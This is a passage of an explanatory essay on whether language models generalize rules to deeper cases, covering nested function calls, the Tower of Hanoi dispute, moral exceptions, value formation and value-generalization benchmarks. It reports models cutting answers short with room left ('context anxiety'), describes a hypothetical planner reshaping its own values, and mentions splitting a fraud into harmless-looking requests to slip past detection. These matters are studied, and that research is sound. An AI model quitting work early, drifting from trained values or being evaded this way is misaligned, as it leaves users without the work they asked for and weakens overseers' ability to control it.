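A program can also divide the work so that the network never has to carry out a long sequence of steps. Zhang and colleagues used a program to cut each of their nested plans into pieces no deeper than the network's training depth and give the network each piece separately. On plans beyond the extrapolation depth, networks that had mastered their training depths solved at most 4% in one pass, but averaged at least 98.7% when the program split the plans.

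The researchers then gave a similar task to 11 open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. Each prompt lists some short Python functions, such as

lamp(x) = x + 2

door(x) = lamp(x) + 3

bell(x) = door(x) + 1

and asks for a value such as bell(4), which is 10. The depth is the number of functions in the chain, here three. Comment lines keep the list at 26 lines whatever the depth. The model may write at most eight tokens, so it has no room for a chain of thought.

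With a single call, accuracy was between 88% and 100% at depth 1 but no higher than 15% at depth 8. Another setup used one call per function. The first call works out lamp(4), the program puts that value into the list, and the next call works out door(4). At depth 8, this raised accuracy for eight of the models from 1–15% to 43–99%. One of them, Mistral-Small-24B, still answered 70% correctly at depth 24.

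If each call succeeds independently with probability p, all eight calls succeed with probability p⁸. A final accuracy of 43% corresponds to about 90% per call, and 99% to about 99.9%. The remaining failures look more like errors accumulating across calls than like a fixed depth limit.

It is less clear whether these models have the rule for nested calls. They can evaluate one function, but the program set the order, carried each result forward and determined when to stop. The models and the program together follow the rule, just as the capped counter does when a routine deletes matched pairs for it. But choosing the order was probably not the main obstacle. When the prompt listed the order of the calls and asked for the answer in one go, average accuracy changed by at most 9 percentage points. The models seem to have lacked somewhere to put intermediate results, which favours a shortage of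 resources over a missing rule.

The other three models, all from the OLMo-2 family, barely improved. At depth 8 their scores rose from 0–3% to 4–6%, and at depth 2 they did worse with two calls than with one. In every call after the first, the model has to find a stored value and use it in another function. These models may be poor at that, which would explain why the extra calls helped them so little.

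### The puzzle dispute of 2025

Reasoning models write their own intermediate steps and choose the order, so they need no outside program. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles of adjustable size. They reported that the models still failed abruptly as the puzzles grew.

The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution is recursive. The solver moves the N − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the smaller ones on top of it. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. As puzzles neared the size at which accuracy fell sharply, the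 models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although most were well under their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month. Some of the failures came from river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people, which can't be solved with the boat provided. In Hanoi, models sometimes stopped on purpose and wrote that the full list of moves would be too long. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

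Shojaee and colleagues later removed the impossible puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but defended their main finding. Models also failed at river crossings that take only 11 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th of 255, long before the model reached its output limit. Lawsen himself estimated that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at least 12 disks, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at eight or nine.

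Hanoi is a poor test of depth because depth and length grow together. Each extra disk adds one level of recursion, but the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which roughly doubles. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 99.7%, however many disks there are. Its chance of a perfect solution is then

0.997^(2^N − 1),

which is 68% for seven disks, 46% for eight, 22% for nine and 5% for ten. Accuracy collapses within a few disks even though this model has no limit on depth at all.

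*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the effect of answer length from that of the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi by always using ten disks and asking only for the first c moves. It also shuffles the disks' labels so that a memorized solution doesn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, in a pattern consistent with small random errors building up, so length can cause the collapse even when the number of disks stays the same.

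That may not be the whole explanation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was nearly perfect on five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. If it made an error about once every 40 moves regardless of the number of disks, it would have failed more than half of those puzzles. Either its error rate rose with the number of disks, or it had memorized the five-disk solution.

Giving up early also caused failures, though it mattered more for some models than others. *Lost in Context* (2026) sorted failures on Hanoi into those caused by limited ability and those caused by "context anxiety", roughly a tendency to cut an answer short when there is still room to finish it. Context anxiety accounted for 73.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures, but only 10.7% of the later Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Lawsen's complaint therefore fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the original study, much better than it fits Claude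 Sonnet 4.5.

### Newer models, with and without code

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested two much newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on a task with a hidden formula made of many terms. Each term checks whether three particular bits out of 12 are all 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the active terms are true. The model receives the first g terms and 32 rows of data, and has to find the next term. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each row, remove that contribution, and see which of 220 possible terms explains what is left.

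| Known terms (g) | Sol, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, no tools | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Both models used high reasoning effort, so they could write long chains of thought even without tools. Newer models have since overtaken both and may get further without tools. The results still fit the pattern Lawsen described, in which a model that fails to carry out a long procedure itself can succeed by writing a program for a computer to run.

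Koplow and colleagues' "depth", g, is closer to a measure of length, because none of the known terms depends on the result of another. With 127 known terms, a model has to check about 2,000 active terms across the 32 rows. The collapse is therefore good evidence that models make errors in long calculations, but weaker evidence of a limit on how much nesting they can handle.

In a further experiment, two smaller Qwen3 models had a correct procedure in their context but could not carry it out by hand. After a model had solved one step with code, the researchers turned off code execution but left the working program in its context. On the next step, both models scored no better than chance, even when allowed to revise their answer up to three times.

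Shojaee and colleagues object that tools hide the ability they want to measure, as a calculator would in an exam on integration. The objection is fair if the question is what the model can do alone. Someone who deploys a model with a code interpreter has more reason to care about the combined system, and how deep that system can extrapolate on these tasks may depend mainly on whether the program is correct.

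Both remedies require the task's structure to be explicit. Python's syntax shows which function calls which, so a short program can split the chain into single steps, and a Boolean formula can go straight to an interpreter. A fraud that someone has divided into six harmless-looking requests has no such notation, so someone would have to identify its levels before a model or a program could work through them one at a time.

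## What counts as depth in a moral situation?

Anyone can find the depth of a bracket string by counting. Moral situations have no such notation, and several quantities could serve as depth. A good measure should count steps that depend on one another. A tester also has to be able to increase it while keeping everything else the same. Otherwise, a failure could have some other cause.

### Five candidate measures

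| Measure | Do the steps depend on one another? | Can a tester vary it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions within exceptions | yes | yes, by rearranging the same exceptions |
| Duties in conflict | usually not | rarely, since each duty adds its own stakes |
| Beliefs about others' beliefs | yes | yes, by changing who knows what |
| Steps between act and harm | yes | only with care over probability and responsibility |
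| Length of a course of action | not necessarily | yes, by repeating a simple choice |

Exceptions can nest, much like brackets. When an exception has its own exception, a solver must know whether the inner one applies before they can tell whether the outer one stands. Five exceptions that all attach to the main rule have depth 1, while a chain of five, each attached to the one before, has depth 5, even if both are equally long. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) similarly used invented statutes, setting their width (the number of separate definitions leading to each term) independently of their depth (the number of definitions a reader must apply in succession). By its count, many sections of the United States Code reach depth 5.

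Conflicting duties are more like side-by-side brackets than nested ones. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and then comes across an accident has two duties to weigh: keeping the promise and helping. A third duty would give them more to consider, but they could assess it without first deciding between the other two.

A moral situation can have several levels of beliefs about other people's beliefs. Suppose a woman selling a car says nothing about a fault. If the buyer already knows about it, her silence does not mislead him. If she doesn't know that he knows, she may still be trying to deceive him. If he knows that she is trying to, he may be testing her honesty. Someone designing a test can add these levels by changing who overheard what, while keeping the car, the fault and the price the same.

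The number of steps between an act and a harm is harder to isolate. Each extra step usually makes the harm less likely, which is a good reason to judge the act less severely. To keep the chance of harm at 50% when all steps are equally likely, each step must have a probability of 71% in a chain of two and 89% in a chain of six. If the steps are other people's free choices, many people would also say that responsibility shifts to those who make them. A system may therefore be right to be more lenient at six steps than at two.

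Of the possible measures of depth, length is the easiest to vary but the least like depth itself. A bookkeeper who makes a thousand honest entries repeats the same simple choice a thousand times. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) separates length from depth in arithmetic by comparing long chains of shallow operations with single expressions nested seven deep, and concludes that language models struggle with depth, not only with length.

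### A secret with five exceptions

Suppose a hospital tells its doctors to keep what patients say confidential and adds a chain of exceptions. Each row below includes all the facts in the rows above it. The last column shows a heuristic that uses only the first two exceptions.

| Depth | Policy | Right verdict | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep what a patient says in confidence | keep | keep |
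| 1 | unless the patient has an infection that could seriously harm their partner | disclose | disclose |
| 2 | unless the partner already knows about the infection | keep | keep |
| 3 | unless the partner wrongly believes it is cured | disclose | keep |
| 4 | unless a clinic will correct that mistake today | keep | keep |
| 5 | unless the clinic has cancelled the appointment | disclose | keep |

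To state the rule exactly, let eᵢ mean that the condition in exception i holds, and let aᵢ mean that exception i takes effect. Then

aᵢ = eᵢ and not aᵢ₊₁,

and the doctor discloses if a₁ is true. If the first d conditions hold and no others do, exception d takes effect, which cancels exception d − 1, which restores exception d − 2, and so on back to the first. The right verdict is therefore "disclose" when d is odd and "keep" when d is even.

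The heuristic imitates this rule to depth 2. Beyond that it always says "keep", which is right at depth 4 and wrong at depths 3 and 5. A tester who tried depth 4 but skipped depth 3 would overestimate how far it reaches. The bracket counter that sticks at 3 has no such accidental successes on correct strings, since it rejects every one deeper than that. Pooling results across depths would also hide the pattern. Over many deep cases, both the heuristic and a system that guesses would score about 50%, but the guesser would score about 50% at each depth, while the heuristic would score 100% at some depths and 0% at others.

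Whether a heuristic errs by disclosing or by withholding depends on how many exceptions it applies. One that applied only the first exception would output "disclose" at every depth from 1 on, which would wrongly breach patients' confidentiality at depths 2 and 4 instead of endangering partners at depths 3 and 5.

Depth here is a property of the case, because the policy contains the same five exceptions for every patient. A solver that only counted the word "unless" in the policy would always find five and always disclose.

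A single chain of exceptions also takes less memory to work through than brackets do. A solver who goes through the exceptions in order has to remember only the current verdict, flipping it each time a condition holds and stopping at the first that does not. A lack of memory is therefore unlikely to explain failure at depth 3. If each exception had several exceptions of its own, the solver would have to return to unfinished branches and would need something like the bracket checker's stack.

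### Exceptions in insurance and law

Real documents contain chains like this. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, modelled one on the insurance that covers large building projects:

| Claim | Does the insurer pay? |
|---|---|
| Repairing a defective part | no |
| Damage that the defect causes to other property | yes |
| Damage done in order to reach the defect | no |
| The same, on a project worth at least £100 million | yes |
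| The same, if the defect is in the design | no |
| The same, on a project worth at least £500 million | yes |

In March 2026 GPT-5.4 judged 56 of 58 such claims correctly. In one of its two errors, it refused a claim on a £500 million project but accepted the identical claim at £800 million. Both claims go equally deep into the chain, so the threshold probably caused the error. In April, under the same model name and with the same prompt, it judged all 58 correctly, along with 16 others. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, improved from 79% to 88% but still failed on some of the harder cases.

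Simpson and colleagues also invented a law for spacecraft crews. Pilots need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, but anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right in March and 67 in April. One case it struggled with was a 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence, who qualifies only through the last exemption. The age exemption is irrelevant to this case, so the failure looks more like overlooking a separate exemption than losing track of nested ones. Prompting the model to consider each exemption independently reduced wrongful refusals from seven to four, but led to 20 wrongful approvals and lowered accuracy from 90% to 65%. Simpson and colleagues' company develops a rule engine as an alternative to language models, so it has an interest in such failures, though their paper plainly reports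 how many had disappeared within a month.

*From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models more broadly, using 2,290 items from Chinese law, American tax law, European privacy law and company policies. The models had to work out which clause overrides which. The paper defines depth as the length of the longest chain of exceptions, so a direct exception has depth 1 and an exception to that exception has depth 2. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how well a model attached each clause to the right place.

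| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The researchers compared provisions of similar length and attributed the drop to depth. But the scores are low even without exceptions, because the task requires models to mark the exact words of each clause. The same three models did no worse at depth 2 or more than at depth 0 when scored on the overall shape of the exceptions. They could often detect that an exception had its own exception, but matched it to the wrong text.

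Chen and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a diagram of the exceptions before it answered legal questions. The diagram raised its accuracy by only half a percentage point across all questions whose statute contained an exception, but by about six points on those where the exception affected the outcome. This fits the distinction between the depth of a policy and the depth of a case. The diagram made GPT-4o-mini less accurate on both sets.

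### Nesting in the values or in the facts

The hospital's five exceptions all depend on whether the partner will remain in serious danger without realizing it if the doctor says nothing, so a doctor doesn't have to learn them separately. A doctor who understood this could handle a sixth exception that nobody had written down, which would not be possible just from memorizing the first two.

The nesting is now in the facts, since whether the partner is in danger depends on what they believe, which depends on whether the clinic corrects them, which depends on whether the appointment goes ahead. A model that gets depth 3 wrong may therefore value the right thing but reason badly about the situation. A tester can check by asking the model whether the partner is in danger and what the doctor should do. If it gets the first question wrong, it has a reasoning problem, but if it gets that right and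 still says the doctor should keep the secret, the problem is in its values or how it applies them.

So the depth of a moral case depends on how someone states the rule, whereas "(((())))" has depth 4 under any description of the nesting rule. But some chains of exceptions don't reduce to one principle. Nobody could work out the £500 million threshold from the purpose of insurance, so a model has to read the clause.

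### Verdicts without an answer key

Bracket strings have definite right answers, but the people who write the answer key for moral cases may disagree, and they have more chances to disagree as depth grows. If two people agree about each exception 95% of the time, and their agreement on one exception is independent of the others, they will agree about every exception in a five-exception case only 77% of the time. If a model's agreement with the key falls at greater depth, the model may be getting worse or the key may be less reliable. Law is more settled than morality, yet Chen and colleagues marked 8.6% of their items as ambiguous, mostly because the text did not specify how overlapping exceptions fit together.

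The hospital's policy at least has a last exception. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, uses the term "crucial consideration" for one that would overturn the conclusion someone would otherwise reach. *Crucial consideration*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, gives an example with several in a row. A vegan comes across the argument that eating animal products is permissible because demand for them increases the number of animals. The vegan then decides that farm animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, and goes back to a vegan diet. Effects on wild animals or on the climate could reverse the verdict again. Nobody knows how many more reversals there are, so no tester can write down the final right answer.

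Some philosophers doubt that there is a rule to approximate. Jonathan Dancy, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, defends the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. His main argument is that the same fact can be a reason for something in one case and a reason against it in another. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, an act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour when the act is a protest against an unjust law. Dancy compares moral knowledge to knowing the word "and". Competent speakers can use it in "two and two make four" and in "the smoke rose higher and higher" without relying on a core meaning that covers both.

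An opponent could use the hospital policy to reply that a short formula can describe a reason that changes sides when a further fact is added, just as it describes a verdict that flips with each exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports a similar reply from defenders of principles, who say that reasons can vary with context and still follow a pattern, as long as a limited number of considerations can cancel or enable them in regular ways. Some go further and argue that people could not judge new cases reliably unless such a pattern existed. If Dancy is right, though, nobody can define the depth to which a model imitates the moral rule, because there is no rule. A tester could still compare the model's verdicts with those of people who judge well.

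W. D. Ross took a position in between. He listed several duties, such as gratitude, that always count for something, but he gave no exceptionless principle for settling conflicts between them. If "always keep confidences" and "always warn people in danger" were both absolute rules, the case of the patient with the infection would show that one of them is false. On Ross's view, both duties remain in force and the doctor has to judge which matters more. A case with only two duties can therefore be as hard as any other, even though nothing in it is nested.

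R. M. Hare's theory best fits the idea of a depth-bounded heuristic. Hare, a kind of utilitarian, divided moral thinking into two levels. In daily life, people should follow simple rules such as keeping promises. When the rules conflict or a situation is strange, they should turn to critical thinking, which asks what would be best for everyone affected and can also revise the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with investing, where "buy low and sell high" defines success but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful advice. For Hare, everyday morality is an approximation, and there is nothing wrong with that as long as critical thinking can take over. An AI system with only the everyday rules would have no critical thinking to turn to. But Hare's standard for the right answer is utilitarian, and many people would reject it.

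### Unfamiliar and extreme cases

Moral heuristics can also fail without any nesting. In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that much of everyday morality consists of rules of thumb that work well in ordinary cases but fail when people apply them outside the conditions that justified them. Lying is wrong, for example, but it is probably obligatory if it would save a life. This case is only one exception deep, so if a model gets it wrong, that is probably because the case is unlike those it learned from.

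Sunstein acknowledged that errors are harder to prove in moral judgment than in factual or logical judgment. People tend to guess that more words end in "ing" than have "n" as their second-to-last letter, which must be wrong because every word ending in "ing" has "n" in that position. No comparable fact or logical proof shows that utilitarians or their critics are using a faulty heuristic. Sunstein therefore looked for errors that people with different moral theories could all recognize. He also distrusted intuitions about exotic cases, because heuristics formed in ordinary life are unlikely to be reliable there.

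Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, objects that Sunstein offers a theory of performance errors without a theory of the competence behind them. It is hard to call a judgment a slip without some account of what the person was trying to apply. Mikhail also defends exotic cases, such as runaway-trolley dilemmas, because scientists who study the mind routinely use unfamiliar stimuli to uncover hidden structure. Bracket research supports him, since only strings unlike the training data separated EQUAL-COUNT from NESTED. The bracket researchers already knew which answer was right, but an exotic dilemma can show which rule a model follows even if nobody agrees on which rule it should follow.

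The blogger Scott Alexander argues that disagreement is bound to grow at the extremes. His starting point is that the person with the strongest arms is rarely the person with the strongest grip, although the two kinds of strength go together. Suppose two normally distributed traits have correlation ρ, and someone is x standard deviations above average on the first. On average, that person's lead is smaller on the second by

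(1 − ρ) × x

standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9 the gap is only 0.1 for someone slightly above average (x = 1), but 0.4 for someone exceptional (x = 4). Alexander applies this to happiness. Scandinavians come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives, and Latin Americans when they ask about positive emotions. Two people could learn the word "happy" from the same clear examples, attach it to different things, and never find out until they had to compare a Finn with a Costa Rican.

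Alexander thinks moral theories work the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict rights all learned from cases in which stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. They agree about those cases, much as several train lines in the San Francisco area share a track before they split. Taken to the extreme, utilitarianism might imply that we should turn the matter of the universe into tissue that feels euphoria. Alexander admits that the comparison with strength is imperfect here, because the person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, while by other theories that universe is an abomination rather than a close second. The argument is less troubling for someone who believes in moral facts independent of human opinion, who can say that one of the theories is right even where they diverge.

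The recommendation about euphoria is extreme but not deep, because it applies "more pleasure is better" only once, to an enormous quantity instead of an ordinary one. A model could resolve five nested exceptions perfectly and still go wrong once it has the power to act on that scale. Such a model would be more like quus, which departs from addition once the numbers are large enough, than like a bracket counter with a cap.

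### How heuristics might become values

So far the heuristics have stayed fixed, but a capable system might examine and change its own. *Value Formation*, an online essay on AI alignment, sets out a model of how this could happen. Training first gives an agent many shallow heuristics, each favouring certain actions in certain situations. Later the agent acquires a general ability to plan. The planner cannot directly see what the heuristics are for, so it observes when they fire and infers what each one tends to achieve. These inferred aims are contextual goals. The planner then looks for broader goals that would explain several of them at once, and pursues those instead.

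In the essay's example, a woman who instinctively recoils from murder concludes that what she really dislikes is people dying, and becomes willing to kill a serial killer. Her new value covers new situations, but it also changes her verdict on a case that her old heuristic already covered. The same could happen with the doctor. A doctor who reflects on "keep secrets" and "warn people in danger" might arrive at the question about unrecognized danger, which gives the right verdict at every depth. But the doctor might equally arrive at "prevent harm" and, caring about nothing else, could disclose secrets that the policy protects.

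The result can also depend on the order of events. Suppose someone likes pictures of spiders, likes reading about them, and panics when one is nearby. In a country with few spiders, this person may decide "I like spiders", then revise that to "I like spiders from a distance" after moving somewhere with many of them. If all three reactions had been active from the start, the person might have concluded something closer to indifference. Several sets of final values can fit the same heuristics. This is the same problem as underspecified training data, except that the system's own reflection now chooses among the possible values.

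*Value Formation* draws on shard theory, which holds that an agent's values consist of many influences, called shards, which training builds up and which are each active in particular contexts. On this view values are made of heuristics, so it is a mistake to treat heuristics as a poor substitute for them. Even the habit of folding a blanket in a certain way counts as a very weak proto-value. If this is right, whether a model has good values depends on how its heuristics combine when they conflict and what it does with them when it reflects, not on whether it relies on heuristics at all. The essay offers a theoretical model and some examples from human life in support, but no experiments, and it assumes that training will produce a planner.

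Other alignment writers are more optimistic and argue that values are easier to learn than capabilities. People constantly write about what they care about, so a model that learns to predict text gets a lot of evidence about human values. Judging whether an outcome is good also seems simpler than bringing it about. Even a bag of heuristics might therefore capture human values quite closely before the system becomes very capable. The hospital example gives this view some support, since the moral principle was short and the hard part was the facts.

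The argument has two weaknesses. It relied partly on AI agents' poor performance at long practical tasks, which has since improved greatly. It also compares how easy the two things are to learn, but the question here is how far each one extends. Developers can train capabilities on very deep problems because a computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid. They have no such check for moral verdicts, so the moral examples they train on may stop at the depth where people stop agreeing. A model that can predict what people value may also not act on it, and only experiments on its behaviour can settle whether it does.

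### When a heuristic is good enough

Suppose a system handles N cases a day, a share p of them lie beyond the depth its heuristic can handle, and it gets a share w of those wrong. It then makes

N × p × w

such errors a day. With a million cases, of which 1 in 10,000 is too deep, the heuristic that reads two exceptions would get about half of the 100 deep cases wrong, or 50 a day. For restaurant recommendations that hardly matters. For medical secrets it might be intolerable, particularly since nobody can take back a disclosure.

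The system could avoid these errors without the full rule. If it detected when a third exception might apply and asked a person, it would ask about 100 questions a day and get none of the deep cases wrong by itself. A heuristic that detects its limit in this way can be safer than one that handles deeper cases but always answers. The bracket checker that rejects any string as soon as four brackets are open also stops at a limit, but it rejects the hard cases instead of passing them on.

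However, the limit has to be visible, and people may try to hide it, for example by splitting a fraud into six harmless-looking requests so that no single request looks deep. The share p also no longer describes ordinary life once people choose cases because the system fails on them. Even without such people, p will probably rise as developers give AI agents longer and more complicated work.

Reading every exception has dangers of its own. Suppose a caller tells the doctor that the partner wrongly believes the infection is cured. If the claim is true, the doctor should disclose, but a caller who wants the information has a reason to invent it. Let q be the probability that the claim is true, S the harm of wrongly staying silent and T the harm of wrongly telling. If the doctor has to decide at once, disclosing is better only when

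q > T / (S + T).

A probability of 10% is enough to justify disclosing if silence would do ten times as much harm as telling, but the doctor needs to be at least 91% sure if telling would do ten times as much harm as silence. A system that can't check such claims may do better with a rule that ignores the third exception, even if it fully understands the exception. Its behaviour would then match the depth-bounded heuristic's on every such call, and a tester could distinguish the two only by giving the system a reliable way to verify what the caller said.

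## Do language models learn values or the surface patterns that go with them?

Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to work in family medicine. An AI assistant with a record of these choices could infer that the patient wants clear explanations, or that the patient wants family doctors. The record fits both, just as the training strings in the bracket experiments fitted both counting and nesting. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on ambiguities of this kind.

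### Values paired with surface features

The benchmark uses eleven values. Six, such as justice and avoiding harm, are duties from W. D. Ross's list, and five, such as tradition and security, come from a psychological theory of basic values. The benchmark pairs these values with morally irrelevant features, such as whether an AI system addresses people formally or informally. Crowdworkers rated 38 candidate features, and the researchers kept 20 that the raters considered shallow, neutral and widely applicable.

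Each prompt lists 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, followed by one test question. In the user's choices, a value always comes with the same feature. The test question swaps the features:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User's past choices | avoids harm and adapts to its user (always chosen) | corrects past errors and never adapts (always rejected) |
| Test question | avoids harm and never adapts | corrects past errors and adapts to its user |

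The model has to predict which option the user would choose. It picks option 1 if it goes by the value and option 2 if it goes by the feature. The deep value generalization rate is the share of test questions on which it goes by the value. Guessing would give 0.5.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all released by April 2025, and collected about 105,000 answers. In one additional prompt, they asked the model to reason step by step, and in another, they told it to go by the user's underlying value.

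| Model | Standard prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to use the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| All nine | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The models followed the surface feature about 70% of the time. Their average score of 0.30 is well below chance, so they were not guessing, and all nine scored below 0.5. Larger models did no better. In five comparisons between models of the same family, the smaller model scored higher three times, and the average gap was only 0.07. The user's value made more difference than model size. The score was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, and it was lowest for fidelity and self-improvement.

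Showing the models 40 choices instead of 5 did not help either. Marty and colleagues' account of simplicity would predict this result when the examples fit both rules.

Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered the rate, apparently because the written reasoning kept mentioning the surface features. If the models had inferred the value and lacked only the steps to apply it, the rate should have risen. None of the nine was a reasoning model, so newer models might use the extra steps better. The models also seem to have the concepts they need, since they matched values to the right options with high accuracy when the researchers stated the values. They had trouble inferring a value from a list of choices.

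### How much the 0.30 shows

The evidence does not determine the right answer to the test question. A user who always picked adaptive systems may care about adaptiveness itself, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable. They suggest that differences between models, or changes over time, may be more informative than the raw rate of such predictions.

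A human score on the models' task would help, but none of the paper's three human checks measured one. In one check, participants who already knew the user's value predicted the choice in 91% of cases. This shows that the options were clear, but not whether people would have found the value themselves from 20 or 40 examples that a surface feature fitted equally well.

The pairing is also a deliberate worst case, because the value and the feature always appear together in the examples. In real records, one would sometimes appear without the other, and even a few such cases could change which one the model learns.

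The benchmark's most important limit for alignment is that it tests what a model infers about a user from examples in the prompt, not the values that training has built into the model's weights. A model could misjudge what a stranger wants from an AI legal assistant and still refuse, reliably and for good reasons, to help with a fraud. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that the results reveal an inductive bias the models acquired in training. If the same bias operates during alignment fine-tuning, a model might learn the style of good answers more readily than the reasons for them, but the benchmark can't show that this happens.

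The test questions are no more complex than the examples. The benchmark resembles the test that separated EQUAL-COUNT from NESTED, and a model could get a perfect score of 1 and still follow the value only in simple situations.

### Training on one value at a time

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained 66 values from Anthropic's constitution into the weights of four open-weight base models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model for each value, using two methods. The first used 4,000 pairs of responses in which one response fitted the value clearly better than the other. The second used model-written responses, all in line with the value, to prompts drawn from a set of 5,000. The main comparison uses only the 49 values that had enough data for the first method.

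They then tested every copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. About 340 of these involve any given value. Let a be the original model's average score for acting on some value, from 0 to 1, and let a′ be the score after training on a different value. The effect of the training is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a), if the score rose or stayed the same

G = (a′ − a) / a, if it fell.

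Suppose a model scores 0.6 for acting on honesty, and training it on kindness raises this to 0.7. The training closed 0.1 of the 0.4 gap to a perfect score, so G is 0.25. If the score fell to 0.45 instead, G would be −0.25. Repeating this for every pair gives a table of 49 rows and 66 columns for each model and training method.

If values spread by their stated meaning, training on one value should mainly strengthen others with similar descriptions. To test this, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured how similar the descriptions were, using a standard program that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar vectors. They ranked the pairs of values by this similarity and compared the result with the ranking by G. The correlation was 0.05, close to zero.

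Internal activity predicted much better how training on one value would affect another. For each value, the researchers gave the base model some responses that supported the value and some that opposed it, and took the difference in its average activations. Ranking pairs of values by the similarity of these differences gave a correlation of 0.45. Any method of this kind could reach at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on kindness may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness.

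A developer therefore can't predict from the wording of a constitution how training on one of its values will change the others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, an effect that nothing in the definition of empathy would suggest.

However, a correlation of only 0.05 across all the pairs is compatible with a strong effect between similar values, such as honesty and truthfulness. The researchers had removed duplicates from the list, so it contains few near-synonyms, and most of its roughly 3,000 pairs are of largely unrelated values. A short description also captures little of what a value means. When the researchers gave the same sentence program examples of behaviour instead of descriptions, its predictions improved substantially.

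The 0.45 leaves open whether the effects of training spread through values or through surface patterns. When a model processes a kind reply, its activations reflect the warm tone as well as the kindness. If two values usually appear in the same tone, training on one could strengthen the other through the tone alone. The researchers also sorted a larger set of 266 values by how similar they are inside the model and found four groups, which they call attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. These groups could be families of values or ways of talking. Telling which would require training each value in several tones.

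To test how firmly trained values hold, the researchers also trained 64 copies of one model, each on a random set of six values. They then inserted a reply that went against those values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. Models returned to their trained values more often when the six values had similar internal signatures (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions was not a statistically significant predictor.

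Some evidence suggests that models learn more than surface patterns. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studies models trained to have compassion for animals before their final fine-tuning. The compassion carried over to other languages better than the gains in general moral reasoning from fine-tuning on code, which appeared only in English, so it can't consist only of English phrases. However, the contrast is weaker than it looks. The code-tuned model answered in the language of the prompt more often, and Hindi answers scored lower than English ones whichever model wrote them. Part of the code-tuned model's apparent loss therefore came from the language in which it answered.

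### Verdicts borrowed from similar cases

A model can also judge new moral cases by their resemblance to old ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, think current training methods teach little more than this. They started with a task in which a model reads a short description of a situation and names the moral concern behind it, such as care, fairness or authority. In their data, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding marijuana use from one's mother both fall under authority, although the descriptions share almost no words or events.

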